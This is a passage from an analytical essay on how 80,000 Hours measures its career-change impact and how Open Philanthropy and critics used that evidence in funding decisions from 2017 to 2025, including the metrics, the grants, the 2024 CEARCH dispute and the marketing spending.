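2. It takes hundreds of hours to put together.
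3. It requires many judgment calls, on which different raters often disagree, and the same rater may disagree with their own earlier answer.
4. Most of the figures come from interviews by 80,000 Hours' own staff, and people may tell them what they want to hear.
5. Staff can't publish the case studies.
6. It captures only a small fraction of the organization's impact.
7. It leaves out side effects on other people.

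The fourth and fifth problems are the most serious for outsiders. Cotra found the earlier exaggeration by going back to the people concerned, which a reader of the published totals can't do.

Mayer preferred to weigh several kinds of evidence together: Open Philanthropy's survey, the EA Survey, 80,000 Hours' user survey, its in-depth case studies, data on how people use its services, and its own and others' impressions of the quality of its published work. Only the first two come mainly from outside 80,000 Hours, and Open Philanthropy is its largest funder. The 2020 survey therefore carries more weight in 80,000 Hours' view of its own impact than a one-off outside study normally would.

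### Reporting since 2023

While fundraising in December 2023, 80,000 Hours said that it had tracked 604 plan changes by the end of 2022. It guessed that the true number was closer to 2,000 because it hears about only a fraction of them. Some changes surely go unreported, but this guess is more than three times the recorded number. 80,000 Hours also expected people to change their plans one to four years after their main contact with its services, so these totals reflect little of the effect of its most recent work.

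80,000 Hours' public reviews have become much shorter. The 2019 review was 109 pages, the 2020 review 42, and the review covering 2021 and 2022 only 14, all without appendices. 80,000 Hours said that combining 2021 and 2022 had saved hundreds of hours of staff time. In that review it also guessed that its impact per staff member was still showing diminishing returns.

The latest review, by 80,000 Hours (2025), covers 2023 to mid-2025 and gives no new totals for CBPCs or DIPYs. The organization wasn't fundraising at the time and chose to publish a minimal version. It warned that this version was more positive than a longer one would have been. The review relies on the 2024 EA Survey, in which 59% of respondents said 80,000 Hours was important in getting them involved in EA. On a separate question, 34% named it among the largest influences on their ability to have a positive impact, second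 only to personal connections.

The review also reports that 80,000 Hours knew of 142 people who got a job or other opportunity in 2024 that they had found on its job board, and thought the true number could be up to three times higher. Some of them would presumably have seen the same vacancy elsewhere. The counterfactual evidence is better for its sourcing program, which sends employers lists of candidates. Between 2023 and mid-2025, the program ran 491 searches and learned of 24 placements in which its lists had made some difference. In 15 of those cases, the employer hired someone who hadn't applied and whom it wasn't otherwise considering. This is good evidence that 80,000 Hours made the match, though not that the new hire did more good than the runner-up would have.

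In spring 2025, an internal analysis led 80,000 Hours to cut its marketing budget from about $3 million a year to $1 million. The organization had spent $4.8 million in two and a half years on social media ads and YouTube sponsorships, and it concluded that the ads weren't attracting especially promising users as cheaply as it wanted. It wouldn't have seen this problem from readership numbers alone, since website visits had kept growing through 2024.

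As of early 2026, 80,000 Hours says on its website that over 3,000 people have significantly changed their career plans because of it and expect to do more good as a result. Its count had already reached 3,223 by November 2017, when half of the changes had a rating of 0.1.

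## How funders and critics used the evidence

### The grants of 2017 and 2018

Open Philanthropy gave 80,000 Hours $1,125,000 in 2017. Its published reasoning (Open Philanthropy, 2017) started from the roughly 1,500 IASPCs that 80,000 Hours had reported since 2011, at an average cost of about £472 each. Nick Beckstead, who investigated the grant, was fairly confident that at least half of them were meaningful and valuable. If exactly half were, and the rest were worth nothing, each meaningful one cost about £944. 80,000 Hours had based the IASPC on the Giving What We Can pledge, and £944 still looks cheap compared with the $60,000 in extra donations that Giving What We Can estimated per pledge.

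Beckstead had followed 80,000 Hours for several years, spot-checked its documents on individual cases and talked to its CEO. He thought the changes rated 10 were worth somewhat more than 80,000 Hours assumed, and those rated 0.1 somewhat less. Open Philanthropy also believed that a significant portion of the IASPCs came from people who would have made similar changes around the same time anyway, because of other parts of the EA community.

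Open Philanthropy also had reservations. Some of 80,000 Hours' documents seemed "salesy", and they understated what other EA groups had contributed. Many of the biggest successes seemed to have come from networking, which Open Philanthropy doubted could be scaled up. That may be the most important reservation for a funder, because a bigger budget wouldn't buy many more successes of that kind. Cotra rechecked the top cases from the 2018 review and found, in more detail, the same tendency to understate other groups' contributions. But 80,000 Hours was more modest in a fundraising post from the IASPC years, where it conceded that its evidence of impact was less robust than that of some other organizations.

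In December 2016, Open Philanthropy also forecast a 66% chance that 80,000 Hours would claim at least 1,500 impact-adjusted plan changes in 2017, and a 33% chance that it would claim at least 2,400. 80,000 Hours recorded 1,205 on the metric used at the time of the forecasts, which was below both thresholds. On the revised metric, which added ratings of 100 and 1,000, it reported roughly 2,400. That was well above the first threshold, but the second is too close to call because the year's figures work out at about 2,375.

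The old metric seems fairer because it was the only one in use when Open Philanthropy made the forecasts. But the forecasts were about what 80,000 Hours would "claim", and its headline claim was 2,400. If the next grant had depended on the number, the two organizations could have disagreed about which metric to use.

The other forecasts are easier to check. Open Philanthropy gave a 60% chance of at least two new hires, and 80,000 Hours hired three people. It gave a 70% chance that other donors would provide at least $750,000 by February 2017 and a 35% chance of at least $1.25 million. Those donors gave about $1 million over the preceding year.

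The next grant didn't depend on plan changes. Open Philanthropy had said in advance that it expected to give the smallest of three amounts: $1.25 million, what 80,000 Hours raised from other donors in 2017, or what would bring 80,000 Hours' bank balance to $3.75 million. It guessed that the grant would be between $750,000 and $1.25 million. The amount raised from other donors was the smallest, and Open Philanthropy gave $510,000.

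Under this formula, each extra dollar from another donor in 2017 could add a dollar to Open Philanthropy's grant, until one of the other limits applied. This presumably kept 80,000 Hours from relying too heavily on one funder. It also meant that Open Philanthropy's support fell by 55% just after 80,000 Hours had reported twice as many IASPCs as the year before.

### The survey and the later grants

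The 2020 survey was meant to give Open Philanthropy better evidence. In the report on the survey, Rose announced no change in grantmaking policy and described the results as one of many types of evidence that inform Open Philanthropy's views about what works.

Open Philanthropy lists the following support for 80,000 Hours up to 2025:

| Year | General support ($ million) | Marketing ($ million) |
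|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1.13 | – |
| 2018 | 0.51 | – |
| 2019 | 4.80 | – |
| 2020 | 3.46 | – |
| 2022 | 1.25 | 3.00 |
| 2023 | 11.03 | 4.89 |
| 2024 | 6.60 | – |
| 2025 | – | 2.70 |
| Total | 28.76 | 10.59 |

About three quarters of the $39.4 million dates from 2022 or later, after the survey. This doesn't show that the survey caused the increase, because Open Philanthropy had already raised its support ninefold between 2018 and 2019, and its spending on the whole field was growing quickly.

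Open Philanthropy also began giving much less detailed reasons in public. When it announced the $6.6 million grant of October 2024, it described what 80,000 Hours does, mentioned its previous support and named the relevant focus area. Its announcements of the 2023 grants are just as short. None of these announcements, including the one from 2024, cites plan changes, the survey or any other evidence of impact. Open Philanthropy may well have had detailed private reasons, but outsiders can't check those as they could check its published reasons in 2017.

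Open Philanthropy does not seem to have publicly tied the survey to a particular grant to 80,000 Hours. The closest statement is in Claire Zabel's March 2022 post, *Update from Open Philanthropy's Longtermist EA Movement-Building team*. Zabel wrote that research, some of it unpublished, had suggested that past grants were mostly recruiting promising people at reasonable rates. She said that enough people whose work advisers rated highly had reported that the funded projects helped them significantly, including when they weren't prompted with a list. This description closely matches the 2020 survey, though Zabel mentions 80,000 Hours only as an example of a grantee.

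Zabel concluded that the team could spend less time evaluating grants and more time creating new things to fund. There were other reasons to do this, including that longtermist funding had grown a lot and that evaluators learn less from a fifth evaluation of the same grantee than from the first. Still, the survey's main public use seems to have been to justify less scrutiny of existing grantees, and a survey made up mostly of success stories is weak support for that.

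In *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021*, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky named 80,000 Hours among the organization's major EA grants but didn't mention the survey. He also reported that Open Philanthropy had temporarily given its general impact evaluation work a lower priority. Open Philanthropy later cited "survey work" when it explained why it was ending stipends for undergraduates who run student groups, so it was willing to connect such evidence to a funding decision in public, though that decision wasn't about 80,000 Hours.

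80,000 Hours had its own reasons to publish less. When a reader asked for cost-effectiveness figures in 2023, Mayer pointed to a 2020 analysis in which 80,000 Hours estimated that a year of full-time work on its website in 2018–2019 produced about 6.5 DIPYs, compared with 4.1 for the podcast, 3.8 for one-to-one advice and 2.9 for the job board. Staff had since made a rough internal update but hadn't polished it for publication. Mayer said that donors and potential employees either gave such analyses little weight or preferred to do their own from the underlying material. Publishing less is sensible if the main donor has private access to that material, but it leaves smaller donors with less evidence.

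### The 2024 dispute

Some of those smaller donors were unconvinced. In April 2024, the Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research (CEARCH) published a report on funding for "meta" work, which tries to do good indirectly by recruiting people, raising money or setting priorities. The leaders of Meta Charity Funders, a group of donors to such projects, had commissioned it. According to the report, Open Philanthropy provided $299 million of the roughly $419 million in meta funding between 2021 and 2023, so its opinion of a grantee matters far more than any other donor's.

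The report relayed several complaints about 80,000 Hours. Critics said that it had spent enormous sums without a clear positive impact, and that it presented itself as neutral between causes while focusing almost entirely on AI. They also worried that it pushed people into poor early-career jobs, and that sending people to AI companies might make AI more dangerous. Joel Tan of CEARCH later said that the team had had little time to look into the early-career complaint and had given low priority to the one about AI companies.

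These were mostly opinions from interviews, and some people disputed how CEARCH handled its interviews on other topics. An employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism said the report had presented personal comments as the organization's views. Staff at EA Funds, another grantmaker, said it had misrepresented their positions, but Tan stood by his notes. The criticism of 80,000 Hours is better supported in one respect, because one of CEARCH's interviewees came forward to defend that criticism.

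AGB and a spouse had been among 80,000 Hours' largest donors from 2014 to 2018, but AGB no longer had it on the shortlist. Another commenter had cited Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey as good reason to be confident that 80,000 Hours had a positive impact on the people surveyed. AGB thought surveys like the EA Survey were largely beside the point because "influence is not impact", and nobody doubted that 80,000 Hours had had a tremendous influence on the EA community.

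AGB gave two reasons why the influence might not be good. The first, which AGB shares, is that 80,000 Hours ranks AI well above other problems and so draws people away from work that people with different priorities consider more valuable. If someone leaves a global health job that 80,000 Hours values at 10 for an AI safety job it values at 100, it sees a gain of 90. A donor who also values the old job at 10 but values the new one at 5 sees a loss of 5. The donor and 80,000 Hours can agree about what happened and 80,000 Hours' role in it, but disagree about whether the move was an improvement.

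The second is that 80,000 Hours may be more responsible than any other organization for the many people influenced by EA who now work on making AI more capable. AGB did not hold this view but thought it explained why some donors who put AI first wouldn't fund 80,000 Hours either. Someone who thinks such work makes a catastrophe more likely would also give respondents who do it a negative weight in the survey, so an answer that 80,000 Hours "helped a lot" would lower its score. The effect could be fairly large because OpenAI's employees tended to have high weights.

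AGB also described two invented people. Alice had been giving part of her income to charity when 80,000 Hours convinced her that her career mattered much more. She couldn't get any of the jobs it recommended, and ended up neither donating nor doing the work. Bob left a promising cause for an AI job that suited him less well, mainly because he deferred to an apparent consensus in EA. AGB reported meeting far more people like them than while funding 80,000 Hours, but accepted that this circle of acquaintances might be unusual.

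Open Philanthropy's survey would almost certainly have missed Alice. Bob could easily have been in it, and would have said that 80,000 Hours had helped him. He could also count as a CBPC. So most of the evidence about 80,000 Hours would leave Alice out, and would either leave Bob out or record him as a success.

The exception is the organization's own user survey, which included a question about harm. Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours replied that 26 respondents, about 1%, had said that 80,000 Hours reduced their impact, while 1,021 had said that it increased their impact. The common themes among the 26 were demoralization and career choices that were a poor fit, much like the cases of Alice and Bob. Koehler warned against taking the comparison at face value, because people who had a bad experience are less likely to answer. Even so, the results suggest that users who feel worse off are a small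 minority of those still in touch with 80,000 Hours. The survey can't show whether Bob was harmed, since he thinks he is doing fine.

Koehler accepted some of the criticism. She said it was reasonable to disagree with 80,000 Hours about prioritizing AI, and that she personally worried a lot about its advice on working at AI companies. On neutrality, she distinguished between having no fixed commitment to a cause and having no opinion about which is best. She said 80,000 Hours put AI first because it thought people could do the most good there, and that it would change its ranking if it learned this was wrong. AGB doubted this, thinking that an employee who stopped believing AI should come first would probably leave and the organization would carry on as before. Koehler called this a good question and wanted to think about it more.

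David Moss of Rethink Priorities defended 80,000 Hours with data on what its recruits care about. In the 2022 EA Survey, 65.9% of people who had found EA through 80,000 Hours rated global poverty 4 or 5 out of 5 as a cause, compared with 68.0% of all respondents. The figures for animal welfare were 35.6% and 41.9%. Because 80,000 Hours recruits so many people, it still accounted for 12.5% of those who gave global poverty the top rating, making it the second-largest source after personal contacts.

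These figures are good evidence against the view that 80,000 Hours is useless to causes other than AI. A donor who cares about global poverty should give it some credit for bringing in people who share that concern. But the figures measure opinions, and someone can rate global poverty 5 out of 5 while taking a job in AI safety. They also leave out people who have drifted away from EA. When Koehler asked on the EA Forum how 80,000 Hours had influenced the community's direction, one commenter suggested that its low ranking of other causes had made people working on global health and animals feel devalued and less inclined to stay involved. Koehler agreed that this would be an important harm.

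Tan mainly objected to the DIPY. He argued that an outside funder can't easily rely on it because its impact adjustment depends so heavily on one's view of AI, and could even make the total negative. He also wanted 80,000 Hours to be more open about its priorities, and complained that readers had to get 22 paragraphs into its introductory page before learning that it put existential risks first. Another commenter pointed out that 80,000 Hours' list of problems clearly ranked AI at the top. Both are right, and how much the introductory page's delay matters depends on which page people read.

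One commenter thought that the rapid progress of AI had vindicated 80,000 Hours. That progress shows that 80,000 Hours was right to expect AI to become very important, but not that the people it sent into the field have made AI any safer. AGB's Bob confuses the two when he takes ChatGPT as a reason not to reconsider his job.

### What the next dollar buys

A donor who trusts 80,000 Hours' judgment about AI still needs to know what additional money will do. In its 2017 review, 80,000 Hours valued all its past plan changes at 29 times what it had spent, or 9.6 times after accounting for the good its staff could have done elsewhere. For recent changes that more money might buy, the figures were 13.6 and 2.6. It left out one valuable case because that case came from networking. Staff thought the lower figures were probably underestimates, since plan changes tend to look more valuable as more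 information comes in. They also expected the cost per plan change to fall over the next one to three years as the team became more efficient. But Todd later found that 80,000 Hours produced fewer changes in 2018 and 2019 on a higher budget.

Marketing is a clearer example. In 2017, Open Philanthropy set aside $125,000 for it in the first year and about $375,000 for the second, to be released only if the early results were good. 80,000 Hours spent $2.65 million on marketing in 2022, up from about $120,000 in 2021. The 2022 spending included $1.04 million on free books for newsletter subscribers and $910,000 on sponsoring content creators. The time people spent on its website rose by 38% that year after falling by 20% in 2021, so it was only about 10% higher than in 2020.

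80,000 Hours gave several reasons why this comparison is too harsh. It spent most of the money in the second half of 2022, when time on the site was 50% higher than in the same months of 2020. An article about COVID had gone viral in 2020 and inflated that year's figures. The marketing was meant to reach new people, who often take a couple of years to change their careers. Website statistics also exclude time spent reading the free books.

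By a rough calculation, the cost of each extra hour of people's time depends heavily on whether reading the books is counted. Visitors spent about 8,000 hours a month on the site in this period, so a 38% rise comes to around 30,000 extra hours in 2022. If marketing caused all of it, each extra hour cost over $80. Staff guessed that people had spent at least tens of thousands of hours reading the books, and possibly more than 100,000. Including 100,000 hours of reading lowers the cost to about $20 an hour. Neither figure measures the effect on careers, and the staff member who ran the marketing thought that the people it reached were less inclined to use the advice than other users.

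Almost all of the site's earlier readers had come from search engines, social media and word of mouth, at little cost per person. These readers accounted for most of the plan changes 80,000 Hours had counted, but they are a poor guide to how people will respond when 80,000 Hours pays to reach them and they weren't looking for the site. Mayer thought that marketing was significantly less effective per dollar than the other programs, though not necessarily per staff member.

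Open Philanthropy might reasonably have accepted that trade. Zabel had written in 2022 that capable longtermists' time was scarcer than money, and that the team would now usually put saving time ahead of saving money. Marketing uses a lot of money and little staff time, and four Open Philanthropy grants paid for it. But 80,000 Hours cut its marketing budget heavily in 2025, the year of the last of these grants.

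### The 2025 change of strategy

Also in 2025, 80,000 Hours decided to concentrate on advanced AI. The decision partly addresses Tan's complaint about openness but makes AGB's first objection more serious. Based on Moss's figures, a donor who cares mostly about global health could previously value 80,000 Hours for the people it brought into EA as a whole. That argument is weaker if 80,000 Hours puts less effort into reaching people interested in other causes.

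The 2020 survey has a different limitation for donors who do put AI first. It mostly reflects influence from 2015 to 2018, and its rankings combined respondents working on AI with others in biosecurity and community-building. In 2017, 80,000 Hours described how it typically influenced AI careers. Over half of the people who switched to technical AI safety were in their early to mid-20s, had studied a quantitative subject and knew of EA without being active in it. They found 80,000 Hours' articles more concrete than anything else on the topic, applied for coaching, and got a reading list and introductions to researchers. Over 15 people were then aiming for technical safety research at graduate school because of 80,000 Hours.

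This worked partly because AI safety was small and hard to get into. Someone similar today would find more courses and employers without help, and Bergal thinks more people now come to the field directly. 80,000 Hours may therefore make less difference to each person it advises, though a larger field has more jobs to steer them toward.

80,000 Hours thought that only about 40% of the larger plan changes recorded in 2017 had begun to do any good. Many of the other people who had changed their plans were in graduate school or applying to it. If advanced AI arrives within a few years, advice that leads to a five-year doctorate is worth much less than it was in 2017, even if it is just as persuasive. Open Philanthropy's 2023 survey also predates the change of strategy.
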